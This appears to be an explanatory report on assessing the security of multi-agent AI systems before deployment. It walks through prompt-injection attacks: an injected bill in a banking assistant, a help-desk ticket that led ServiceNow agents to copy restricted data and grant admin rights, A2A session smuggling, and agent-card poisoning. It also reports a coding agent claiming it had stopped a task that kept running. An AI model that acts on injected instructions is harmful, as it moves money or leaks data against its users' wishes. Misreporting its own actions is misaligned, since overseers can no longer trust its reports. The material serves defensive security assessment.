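# Assessing the vulnerabilities of multi-agent AI systems before deployment

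## What these systems are and what counts as a vulnerability

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language-model agents that work on a task together. An agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) with a role, written instructions and usually some tools, which are software functions that let it take actions such as searching a database, sending an email or moving money. One agent may write a plan that another carries out, several may debate an answer and vote on it, or a lead agent, called an orchestrator, may split a job among helpers. Developers build systems this way so that specialised agents can share work that a single agent handles badly. This also gives attackers more opportunities, because an agent misled by a piece of text can pass that text to the next. Assessing such a system before deployment means looking for its weaknesses, and testing them,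 before it handles real people's data or money.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, requires such a system to have at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. The participants may all run on the same model, so the number of models does not determine whether a system is multi-agent. A pipeline that plans, criticises and verifies inside a single participant does not qualify, however many steps it has.

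### A banking assistant pays a bill

The simplest common design has two agents, a planner and an executor. For example, *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave such a pair 14 of the 16 customer tasks from a simulated bank. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had built the bank, which has 11 tools, to test single agents. *Position* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *PEAR*, used the same kind of pair for a small attack experiment.

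Suppose a customer asks the assistant to pay a bill saved in the account as a text file. The request goes to the planner. Under Dong and colleagues' instructions, the planner has a list of the bank's tools for reference but may call only one, which reads the state of the account without changing it. It may not ask the customer questions. It must produce a plan in a fixed, machine-readable format. The plan consists of numbered steps, each with the name of a tool, the values to give it and a short note, followed by the outcomes that must hold at the end and the checks that would confirm them.

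A sensible plan for this request has two steps: open the file and pay the amount in it. The planner sends this plan to the executor as a message. The executor's instructions require it to follow the steps in the exact order given, rely only on what the tools return, and never skip a step or invent a tool. It calls the first tool to get the text of the bill and the second to pay the bill from the account. It sends the results back to the planner, which can inspect the account again and write a new plan if something is missing. The customer gets a reply confirming the payment.

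Nothing has gone wrong here, but two details matter later. Someone outside the bank wrote the bill, and its text is now in the system alongside the customer's request and the agents' own instructions. The executor also has no rule requiring it to compare the plan with what the customer wanted.

The success check for this task searches the account after the run for a transaction of 98.70 to the right account number, and passes if it finds one. A run that paid the bill and then sent a second payment to a stranger would also pass. A system's utility, the share of legitimate tasks it completes, therefore does not measure its security.

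### The parts and the formula

He and colleagues break a multi-agent system into parts, each of which has a counterpart in the banking assistant.

| Part | Symbol | In the banking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model of agent *i* | $f_i$ | The language model that runs the planner or the executor |
| Role instructions | $P_i$ | Write a plan and move no money; follow the plan in order |
| Tools | $T_i$ | One read-only tool for the planner; the banking tools for the executor |
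| Communication links | $\mathcal{S}$ | Planner to executor, and back |
| Messages | $\mathcal{M}$ | The plan; the results |
| Rules of trust | $\mathcal{T}$ | None beyond the instruction to follow the plan |
| Environment | $\mathcal{E}$ | Balances, transactions, files |
| Shared memory | $Mem$ | A record of earlier steps, if the designer allows one |
| First query | $Q$ | The request to pay the bill |

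In their formula, the whole system is a bundle of four things, two of which are bundles themselves:

$$S_{MA} = (\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{E}, Mem), \quad \text{where } \mathcal{A} = \{(f_i, P_i, T_i)\} \text{ and } \mathcal{C} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{T}).$$

The system turns a query into an output:

$$Y_{output} = S_{MA}(Q).$$

In words: the system $S_{MA}$ consists of a set of agents $\mathcal{A}$, each with its own model, tools and role instructions; a way of communicating $\mathcal{C}$, made up of links, messages and rules of trust; an environment; and a memory. Put a first query $Q$ into it and an output $Y_{output}$ comes out. (The notation is a little unkind to the reader: plain $T_i$ stands for tools and curly $\mathcal{T}$ for trust.)

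The rules of trust determine whether an agent should accept an incoming message as part of the material it works from. Ideally, these rules would let an agent reject a message that is unclear or makes no sense, but He et al. observe that most existing frameworks let agents act on whatever they receive. The frameworks they name date from 2023, so this observation may be out of date, but it still fits the PEAR executor, which is instructed to follow the plan faithfully.

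Designs differ in which agents have memory and whether they share it. Dong and colleagues tried four settings: each agent keeps its own record of earlier steps, both share one, only the planner has one, or neither has one. A shared record lets the agents see each other's past work, but it also keeps a false entry from one agent available to the other long after the message that carried it.

The formula is useful as a list of places to look for vulnerabilities, but it does not predict how a system will behave. It leaves out that a model can answer the same query differently on two runs. It also treats the reply as the output, although a bank cares most about the change in $\mathcal{E}$, the money that moved. With only one agent, the communication term is empty, and the system is an ordinary single agent whose weaknesses researchers already know fairly well. Anything peculiar to multi-agent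 systems must therefore come from the other agents and the communication between them. He and colleagues leave shared memory out of their analysis of weaknesses because, they say, its design varies too much, whereas Yang and colleagues count stored state as one of six kinds of transition that an attack can cross.

### Injection, jailbreaks and connections

Language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data in the text they take in, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by supplying text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when it arrives as user input that overrides the developer's instructions, and indirect when it arrives in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or the bill in the example. An indirect injection in the bill would enter through a file, cross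 into an agent's working text when a tool opens the file, and cause, for example, a payment that the customer never requested.

A second agent makes this distinction harder to draw. The executor is supposed to obey the planner's message, so the message is an instruction. But if the planner has read the bill, the message may also contain something the biller wrote.

Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though people often confuse them. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with dangerous acts, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around the refusal. Prompt injection may not need a jailbreak. For example, a banking agent normally sends money, so an attacker only has to change who receives it.

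Topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. In a star, every agent communicates with one central agent; in a chain, each communicates with its neighbours; in a complete network, or full mesh, every agent communicates with every other. The banking pair is about the smallest topology possible. In larger systems, the pattern determines how far a bad message can travel and which agents it must pass through.

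Delegation means that one agent hands a task to another, often with the authority to act. The planner cannot make payments itself, but it can cause them, because the executor can make payments and follows the planner's plan. Looking only at the planner's own permissions would therefore understate what an attacker gains by controlling it.

Two protocols, or shared technical conventions, now carry much of this traffic between products from different makers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets agents request tools from a server that another organisation runs. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, connects agents to one another, so that a bank's assistant could deal with a retailer's. Both make a system depend on text and software from more people. The banking example tests neither protocol. Dong and colleagues wrote their own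 tools instead of using outside MCP servers, to keep the tests controllable, so an assessor can learn little from this example about the extra exposure that comes with outside tools and agents.

### Vulnerability, error, attack, incident, risk

A vulnerability is a weakness through which an attacker could break a stated security property of the system. For the banking assistant, one such property might be that money is sent only to payees the customer chose. If text in a bill can cause a payment to anyone else, the assistant has a vulnerability, whether or not anyone has tried to exploit it.

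Now suppose that the executor, with no one interfering, misreads 98.70 as 89.70 and underpays the right payee. The developer should fix this ordinary error, but it does not break the property above. Yang and colleagues likewise count a change in accuracy, agreement or behaviour as a security failure only when it violates a stated protected property. The same mistake becomes a vulnerability if the bank also promises that every payment will match the bill, and a biller learns how to lay out a bill so that the executor reliably misreads it. Assessors who do not write down the properties first will argue about which of their findings are security findings.

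An attack is an attempt to exploit a vulnerability, and it may fail. An incident is an event in a live system that caused harm or broke a property. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be in a particular deployment, so the same vulnerability carries little risk in a demonstration with play money and a great deal in a bank with a million customers. The likelihood depends partly on who might attack and with what access, which belong in the threat model, the statement of what the system must withstand.

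Careful authors mix up incidents, errors and vulnerabilities. He et al. cite a 2025 case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made an unauthorised purchase of $31.43, and they refer back to it when they discuss malicious inputs. But in the original story, by the newspaper columnist Geoffrey Fowler, the agent bought a dozen eggs while running Fowler's errands, and no attacker was involved. The purchase was therefore an incident and an error. It may well point to a vulnerability too, because an attacker could presumably exploit a safeguard that fails to stop an accidental purchase, but someone would have to test that.

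A further distinction applies only to systems with several agents. Finding a vulnerability in a multi-agent system does not show that having several agents caused it. Yang and colleagues separate four cases:

- An inherited effect stays largely unchanged when the connection between the agents goes away. A bill that would fool one agent holding all the tools just as easily is an example.
- An amplified effect exists without the connection, but the connection makes it likelier, wider or more harmful. The planner might turn an injected request into a tidy plan, which the executor then follows more readily than it would have followed the bill.
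- A composition-induced effect appears only when agents or steps combine, as when fragments that are harmless alone add up to a harmful instruction.
- A structurally multi-agent effect concerns a property that has no meaning for one agent, such as the independence of votes.

An inherited vulnerability still needs fixing before the assistant is deployed. Whether a vulnerability is inherited affects which remedy to choose and whether it counts as evidence that a multi-agent design is less safe than a single agent.

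### How people use them in late 2026

Multi-agent systems can now be very large, at least in the laboratory. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. Each worked without internet access in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. Anthropic's team called the run a "toy experiment", and the agents started with 47 lemmas already proved, so it is evidence of what such a team can do under tight controls, not of how companies normally use one.

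The multi-agent systems in ordinary use appear simpler. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". Agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another as a tool, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. By that standard, the banking pair is one of the easier cases.

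The broader usage figures cover agents of every kind, so they give at most an upper limit on multi-agent use. *The state of AI in 2026*, a report on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

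How much freedom companies give their agents is harder to measure. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. It found that 56% of respondents already let some changes to live systems go through on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The 19-point drop in one month is probably due partly to differences in who answered, and the 56% combines firms that already do this with firms that only plan to.

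*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of deployed agents, though it is about a year old. The researchers surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, drawing partly on their own professional networks. Finance and banking was among the leading fields, at 44% of the systems with a stated field. Only 8% of systems mainly served other software instead of people, and 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, which is much closer supervision than in a run of 1,000 agents working for more than a day. But 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data, and the interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they handled largely through design choices such as read-only access.

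## The case for assessing before deployment, and the objections

The most general argument for analysing a multi-agent system as a whole is the one that He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS*, published in June 2025 and revised in May 2026. (LLM-MAS is their abbreviation for a multi-agent system built on large language models.) Without its taxonomy, the argument comes down to this:

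1. Interaction adds attack surfaces. An attacker can target the messages between agents and the trust that agents place in one another, as well as any single agent and its tools.
2. Existing studies cover only some of these surfaces. Most look at one component and a few attack goals, and many present an attack without defining what the attacker can do or what counts as success.
3. Agents hold real permissions. A harmful answer from a chatbot is text, whereas a harmful answer inside an agent system can become a payment or a destructive program that runs.
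4. So a multi-agent system needs an analysis of the whole before anyone can call it trustworthy.

Interaction between agents adds attack surfaces almost by definition, but several agents are not necessarily riskier than one. A designer who splits a job among agents can also split the permissions, or have one agent check another. Weaknesses that cascade between agents create an "elevated risk", according to He and colleagues, but their conclusion can stand without that claim, because new places to attack need examining even if the overall risk has gone down.

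The claim about existing studies is out of date. The 2026 revision still says that no benchmark focuses specifically on multi-agent security, yet its own table of benchmarks marks two, TAMAS and PEAR, as multi-agent. The survey by Yang and colleagues from September 2026 cites more, including A2ASecBench for agents that communicate across a protocol and GAM-BIT for groups of models. But the premise need not depend on how many papers exist. Someone about to deploy a system needs to know whether anyone has tested its particular combination of agents, tools and settings, and for a new system usually no one has.

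The point about permissions seems the most solid, since most of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed handled confidential data.

The word "necessary" is too strong if taken literally, because a system can be secure by luck without anyone having analysed it. What an analysis provides is a reason to rely on the system. He and colleagues define what it would have to find with one formula:

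$$\arg\max_{S\in\Theta_S} Evaluator(S_{MA}, Q, G)$$

Here $S$ is a component that the attacker can alter, such as a message or a tool, and $\Theta_S$ is the set of alterations the attacker can make. $G$ is the attacker's goal, and the $Evaluator$ scores how far the system $S_{MA}$, given the query $Q$, serves that goal. The problem is to find the alteration to $S$ that best serves the attacker's goal. A complete analysis would solve this problem for every component and every goal, but no real analysis can, because $\Theta_S$ may include every sentence that somebody could write in a bill.

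### Why before deployment

These premises do not establish when the analysis should happen. He and colleagues address their call to action to researchers and benchmark developers, not to companies about to launch a product. A bank could accept every premise and still launch its assistant first, then repair weaknesses as they were found, as software companies often do.

To conclude that the assessment must come first, one has to add that some of the harm would be hard to undo, and that an assessment would prevent enough of it to be worth the cost. A rough inequality makes the added premise explicit. Assess first if

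$$q \cdot d \cdot e \cdot L > c,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the system has a serious weakness, $d$ the chance that the assessment finds it and the developer fixes it, $e$ the chance that someone would otherwise exploit it before the developer noticed, $L$ the loss that no later repair would recover, and $c$ the cost of the assessment, including the delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that $q$ is 0.3, $d$ is 0.5, $e$ is 0.05 and $L$ is 2 million dollars. The left side is then 15,000 dollars, so a cheaper assessment pays for itself and a dearer one does not. If attackers are ten times less interested, the figure drops to 1,500 dollars. Nobody knows these numbers well for a real system, and the inequality is mainly useful for seeing which of them an objection disputes.

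$L$ covers only losses that cannot be recovered, such as the disclosure of a medical record. A payment may not count, because a bank can sometimes reverse it. Restricting an agent to read-only access, a common safeguard in deployed systems, therefore does little to reduce $L$ when the agent reads confidential data and has some way to pass it on.

*Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reason to act early. It compares networks of agents to the early Internet, whose builders prioritised connectivity over security, which led to decades of malware and retrofitted defences. The comparison is somewhat convincing for shared protocols, which are harder to change once thousands of organisations depend on them. It is less convincing for one company's pair of agents, which the company can switch off. The Internet also did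 a great deal of good during those decades, so its history shows that adding security late causes lasting problems, but not that delaying the Internet would have been better.

### Agents beyond the model, and systems beyond one organisation

Two related position papers widen the scope of what an assessor should examine. In one of them, *On the Research Priority of Trustworthiness Risks in LLM-based Agents*, Wei, Li and colleagues extend it from the model to the whole agent. They divide an agent into a "brain" (the language model) and modules for perceiving, acting and interacting, and argue that researchers have studied the brain and neglected the rest. As evidence, they note that only 11 of the 41 key papers listed in a 2024 survey of agent risks concerned anything specific to agents. They also compare paper titles at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Papers with agent terms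 in their titles were a quarter as numerous as those with language-model terms overall (181 against 724), but only 12.8% as numerous in the area that covers alignment, safety and privacy (17 against 133).

Title words are a crude measure, and a field can be small because its problems are small. The counts also cover research from before the recent growth in work on agents. They show a gap in attention around 2025, but not necessarily a gap in security. However, Wei and colleagues also cite BrowserART, which found that models that refused harmful requests in a chat often stopped refusing once they were running a web browser. If that holds generally, a model's good safety record is weak evidence that an agent built on it is safe, and a single agent's record may be similarly weak evidence about a system of several agents.

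Ko and colleagues go on to systems whose agents belong to different organisations, with no common authority over them. They list seven challenges:

- teams that form at run time and include agents nobody has vetted;
- collusion between agents;
- conflicting incentives;
- agents that retrain on one another's updates and drift from their purpose;
- data whose origin nobody can trace;
- policies that fail because each agent sees only part of a conversation;
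- the difficulty of keeping data secret while proving that nobody has altered it.

One of their examples shows why assessing each agent separately may not be enough. An outside contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in a department, then asks its human-resources agent who the highest-paid person there is. The rules forbid revealing an individual's salary. Each answer may comply with them, but together the answers reveal that person's salary, even though neither agent has malfunctioned.

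Teams of agents that form at run time are also hard to assess before deployment, because an assessor normally starts from a fixed list of parts, and here the list changes while the system runs. Ko and colleagues propose that operators continuously measure properties such as the share of joining agents that pass identity and behaviour checks, and they suggest halting the system when a measurement falls below a threshold. They give 0.9 as an example threshold, but it is untested. A pre-deployment assessment of such an open system can examine the rules for admitting unknown agents, but it can't examine the agents that will later join.

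A table in the paper marks five of the seven challenges as having no evidence in prior work, and the other two as having partial evidence. The paper presents this as a sign of neglect, and it is, but it also means that the paper's case rests largely on plausible scenarios rather than on problems known to have occurred.

### Reported weaknesses in products

He and colleagues illustrate the danger with news stories, most of which are about a chatbot or a single agent. One covers the use of ChatGPT in connection with the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas, and another covers the unauthorised grocery order by OpenAI's Operator. Two stories from October 2024 cover AI assistants that disclose too much and a hacked AI call centre. These support the premise about permissions and data, but not the one about interaction. Later disclosures about multi-agent products are better evidence.

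The clearest example concerns Now Assist, a set of AI agents from ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use for help desks and other internal services. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software-security company AppOmni, demonstrated the attack on agents that he had deployed himself. He created a user account that could write help-desk tickets but not read other people's. Text in a ticket from that account redirected an agent that read and categorised tickets. That agent could not change records, so it recruited one that could, and the second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket. In further tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to send information out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

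The attack worked because the agents ran with the rights of the person who started the task, an administrator, rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket. It also depended on agent discovery, which lets agents find and enlist one another. The Hacker News (2025) reported that three defaults made this possible: the standard language models supported discovery, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team, and newly published agents were discoverable. But the attack also required the tools to run without human approval, which depends on how the customer sets them up. According to AppOmni, one property that forces supervised tools to run unsupervised is off by default. The press summary that attackers could exploit "default configurations" is therefore accurate about discovery but incomplete about the other conditions.

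ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk, but did not issue a fix. That left customers responsible for finding dangerous combinations of settings, ideally before switching the agents on. Costello's demonstration is not a case of abuse, and AppOmni has an interest in the finding because it sells a product that monitors for this kind of behaviour. But the mechanism is specific enough for a customer to check.

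Testing the two agents separately would probably have missed this weakness, because the categorising agent cannot write to records and the record-keeping agent acts only on requests from other agents. That supports He and colleagues' call to analyse the whole system. It does not show that using several agents made ServiceNow's customers less safe, because a single agent with both sets of tools might well have followed the instructions in the same ticket. The weakness could be what Yang and colleagues call inherited, and finding out would take a matched comparison.

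A more conventional flaw in the same product was more serious. CyberScoop reported that it could have let someone who had not logged in impersonate a legitimate user and act in that user's name, and that its severity score was 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni found the flaw in October 2025. ServiceNow fixed most of its hosted systems on October 30 and supplied patches to customers who host their own. The public entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on January 12. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. Another copy of the entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, lists "Exploitation: none" and classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category that applies to any software. Although the flaw was in a multi-agent product, it is weak evidence that multi-agent systems pose a special danger.

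The other disclosures involve agents that communicate through A2A, the protocol for connecting agents from different makers. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls agent session smuggling. An A2A session can last for several exchanges, with each side remembering what came before. A malicious agent can send further instructions or leading questions between the original request and the final answer. In both of Unit 42's demonstrations, a financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for market news. In one, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, it bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. An ordinary user would have seen only the news summary.

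Unit 42 had not observed the technique in real attacks. It also says the technique reveals no flaw in A2A, since any protocol that keeps a conversation's history would allow the same attack between agents that trust each other. The attack works only if the victim is already connected to a malicious agent, so Unit 42 considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents.

An attack may also begin before the agents exchange any messages. Under A2A, an agent advertises its abilities in an "agent card", which a delegating agent reads when choosing where to send work. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrated that instructions hidden in a card can influence the agent that reads it, if the developer puts the card's text straight into the model's context. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a conference talk, describes the same weakness. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, from Unit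 42's parent company Palo Alto Networks, says that the risks come from how people implement and use the protocol; its credits include a Google coordination team. That makes whoever builds the delegating agent responsible for checking.

### Established security principles first

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, would have developers begin with what security engineers already know. They take most of their principles from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, and apply four:

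- Least privilege: give each part only the permissions and data that its task requires.
- Complete mediation: check every access, every time, and not just the first.
- Defence in depth: use several layers, so that the failure of one does not expose everything.
- Psychological acceptability: do not make security so annoying that people avoid it or turn it off.

Their design, AgentSandbox, shows how these might work together. A persistent agent knows the user's personal details but never deals with outside services. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent, and a "data minimiser" gives it only the facts it needs. An agent booking a hotel, for example, would not receive the user's social security number, so it could not reveal it to a fraudulent hotel. A firewall checks what passes between the temporary agent and the outside world, and a filter checks the result before the persistent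 agent receives it. The system then discards the temporary agent, along with any malicious instructions it has picked up.

Zhang and colleagues compared AgentSandbox with simpler defences on the AgentDojo benchmark, mainly using the model GPT-4o. These are plain averages across the benchmark's four areas (banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack):

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
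|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 44.4% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 85.7% | 27.3% |
| Mark the user's request with delimiters | 75.7% | 28.0% |
| Remove tools the task does not seem to need | 71.2% | 8.9% |
| Stop when a classifier detects an injection | 36.6% | 6.8% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 4.3% |

(Their text gives 58.84% as the attack success rate with no defence, but that is the average share of tasks completed under attack. The attack success rates in their own table average 44.4%.)

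This result is good enough to make the objection serious. If sound design removes nine-tenths of successful attacks, a team with a limited budget should perhaps spend it on design. The advice that followed the Now Assist disclosure was also about design. It recommended human approval for powerful tools, and separate teams so that a harmless agent cannot call a powerful one. A company that had followed the principle of least privilege might have been safe even if it had never heard of second-order prompt injection, AppOmni's name for the attack.

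The reply from He and colleagues is rather conciliatory. They call the principles approach "bottom-up" because it starts from observed weaknesses and adapts known defences, and their own "top-down" because it starts from general threat models. They say that both are useful and that theirs can reveal structural weaknesses that don't show up in isolated cases. That is plausible, but it gives a developer little reason to pay for both.

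Developers who accept the principle of least privilege still need to test ways of applying it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, removing unneeded tools reduced task completion by more than 12 points, while AgentSandbox, which also applies least privilege, reduced it by less than two. Nobody could have known that without measuring. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) identifies a deeper difficulty. A phone app does a known range of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but a language model can do almost anything, and the person who gives it a task may know nothing about security. Although least privilege is standard textbook advice, applying it to agents is therefore still partly a research problem.

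*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that one layer of defence may weaken another and concludes that layered defence needs coordinated design across the whole system. Finding these interactions requires testing the layers together.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues' own figures are only modest evidence. They tested one type of attack, which did not adapt to the defence, on a benchmark built for single agents. In the banking tasks, AgentSandbox completed fewer legitimate tasks under attack than an undefended agent did (67.4% against 78.5%). Moreover, 5.6% of the attacks still succeeded, and a bank would want to know which ones. It makes sense to apply the principles first, because they take little effort and are likely to help, and then to assess the resulting system. On this reading, Zhang and colleagues are right about where to begin, but their objection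 does not weaken the case for assessment.

### Tests cannot prove safety

The objection is correct. He and colleagues' formula is based on the most effective of all available attacks, and a test tries only some of them. A successful attack shows that the best one is at least that effective, but if every attempt fails, the best attack may be one that nobody tried. The gap is probably wider for systems of agents than for single models. Some of the strongest automated attacks on a model use its gradients (measures of how small changes to the input affect the output), and He and colleagues say that calculating these for a complex multi-agent system is infeasible.

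The usual reply is that imperfect tests still find real weaknesses, and that a developer who fixes them is better off. In the inequality, $d$ only has to be large enough to justify the cost. But the objection does mean that a clean result cannot justify a launch on its own, although one serious finding can justify delaying it. A decision to deploy therefore has to rest partly on limits that hold even if an unknown attack succeeds, such as a cap on payments or an approval step outside the model's control. For its session-smuggling attack, Unit 42 recommends a confirmation screen that the language model cannot influence. Developers can check such a control like ordinary software, which makes it easier to trust than a model's record of refusing attacks.

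### Laboratory attacks do not show how common harm is

Every agent attack in the disclosures above was a researcher's demonstration, and Ko and colleagues' scenarios have even less supporting evidence. None of this work shows how often such incidents occur, so a company cannot use it to find out how many similar firms lost money last year through agents misleading one another.

The lack of reported abuse is not necessarily good news, because victims might not know they were attacked. In the Now Assist demonstration, the copying happened under an administrator's own rights, and in Unit 42's demonstration, the user saw only a normal reply. The weight of a vendor's statement that it has no evidence of exploitation also depends on how thoroughly the vendor could look.

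Still, the objection reduces $e$, and therefore the value of an assessment. It is a good argument against spending heavily on every system, but a weak one where a single successful attack would be disastrous, because the size of the loss can outweigh a low probability and attackers may learn quickly once a method is public. Demonstrations are also good evidence that an attack is possible. The Now Assist case shows that a person with almost no rights could reach restricted data in a commercial product, and an assessor can check whether the same path exists in their own system without knowing how often anyone has used it.

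### Better models may remove the problem

Wei and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that perhaps researchers should concentrate on the language model, because a model whose good behaviour carried over to every setting would also make a safe agent. They reply that nobody knows whether training a single model can deal with all these risks, and that work on the other components is practical in the meantime.

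The product cases suggest that a large part of the problem may shrink as models improve, but not all of it. A model that reliably ignored instructions in tickets would have stopped the Now Assist attack. It would presumably also stop poisoned agent cards and make session smuggling much harder. But no improvement in the model would have prevented an outsider from impersonating a ServiceNow user, because that flaw was in the surrounding software. A better model might not prevent the payroll leak either. Each agent in that case gives an answer that is acceptable on its own, and a more capable agent that couldn't see the other conversation would have no more reason to refuse.

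The models tested are also out of date. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, and the newest models in He and colleagues' banking experiment were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, small models that were already behind the frontier in 2025. Their failures are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would behave, but a developer cannot assume that a newer model is free of a given weakness. He and colleagues argue that replacing one agent's custom-trained model with a more capable general one can disrupt how the agents work together, though they offer no experiment to support this. A team that expects models to keep improving should plan to replace them, and each replacement changes the assessed system.

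### Assessment costs time

A full assessment takes skilled people away from other work and delays whatever good the system would do. If a hospital's agents would catch dangerous drug combinations, a three-month delay would also harm patients, although nobody would report that harm as an incident. He and colleagues do not account for these drawbacks in their argument. A "comprehensive" analysis of every component and every goal also has no natural stopping point, so a company that took the word literally would never deploy a system.

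Zhang and colleagues come closest to the issue when they discuss psychological acceptability. They observe that burdensome security mechanisms tend to go unused or get disabled, and they quote Robert Morris's three rules for a secure computer: do not own one, do not power it on and do not use it. Their point is about controls rather than assessments, but a demanding review would fail in the same way if teams learned to evade it.

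The best reply is that the effort should depend on what the agents can do. For a system like Now Assist, much of the value comes from a few questions that an administrator can answer without attacking the system: which agents can call which others, whose rights they use, which tools run without approval, and who can write the text that the agents read. The answers would have revealed the path that Costello used. Testing that takes more effort can be reserved for permissions that make an irreversible loss possible.

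A company can also deploy in stages. An agent that drafts payments for a person to approve has a much smaller $L$ than one that sends them, so the company can start using it while the assessment of automatic payments continues. "Before deployment" then means before granting each new permission, and most of the delay falls on the permissions that can do the most damage. Staging helps less with agents that handle secrets from the first day, because a leak is as hard to reverse in a pilot as in a full launch.

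## Stating who attacks, what they control and what must be protected

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they can change, what they know and what the system must protect. Without one, a tester cannot tell a successful attack from odd behaviour, and two careful testers may reach opposite verdicts on the same system because they assumed different attackers.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether that was done well enough. An assessor needs to answer the first two before testing anything. For the second, Yang and colleagues require a multi-agent threat model to state the attacker's position, capabilities and persistence, as well as which party and which property must be protected.

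### Recording how the system is arranged

Answering the first question requires a description of the system. Yang and colleagues list eight "configuration dimensions", facts about the set-up that affect how far an attack reaches, how long it lasts and how much harm it does.

| Fact | What to write down | In the banking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | Who can send messages to whom | Planner to executor, and back |
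| Protocol | The form of messages, and whether their sender, origin and purpose stay attached | A fixed plan format, with no field for where a value came from |
| Composition | Which agents take part, in what roles and on which models | Two agents, perhaps on the same model |
| Coordination | How separate contributions become one decision | The planner decides; there is no vote |
| State | Where memory sits, who can read or change it, how long it lasts | A record of earlier steps in the task, separate or shared |
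| Membership and trust | Who may join, and who trusts whom | A fixed pair; the executor trusts every plan |
| Authority | Who holds tools, credentials and budgets, and who can pass them on | The executor can pay; the planner can cause payments |
| Oversight | Who can watch the run, and how much of it they see | None in the experiments; a real bank would add logs and fraud checks |

For this assistant, the entries on protocol and authority look the most worrying, because the plan doesn't show whether the account number the executor pays came from the customer or from somebody else's file.

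Authority is harder to record when agents can create other agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports tests of command-line coding agents in which a sub-agent could write files outside its workspace if and only if its parent could, in all 45 runs. Assuming that sub-agents have fewer permissions than their parents would have been wrong for those tools. The power to stop a task also needs checking, because in the same tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that it had stopped a task and deleted it from its list, but the process kept running. *When Child Inherits* (2026) raises the question of whether a new agent receives all of its parent's memory, a selected part or none.

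Published tests often leave such facts out. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 38 include the topology and 32 include information about the models, but only 18 give the exact number of agents. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether their own system resembles the tested one. These facts also tend to change together. If a bank replaces its pair of agents with an orchestrator and five helpers, it changes the topology and probably also which agents share memory and which can make payments.

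### Where the attacker starts

Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions:

- An outsider controls content or services outside the system, like the company that wrote the bill.
- A user acts through an authorised interface, like a customer of the bank.
- A member controls one or more of the agents.
- An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the coordinator, the memory store, the message router or the monitoring.

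*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes three ways an attacker could reach the member position. A developer may install an agent from an untrustworthy third party, one of several organisations that run the agents may be malicious, or an attacker may break into the computer that runs an honest agent. The paper also assumes that agents under one attacker's control collude, which seems right, since nothing would stop them.

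Attackers in the same position can have different capabilities. A biller who can fill in one line of text and a company whose tool answers every request are both outsiders, but the company has far more chances to mislead the agents. Yang and colleagues therefore want the threat model to list what the attacker can alter: messages, routing, shared memory, membership, tools or delegated authority.

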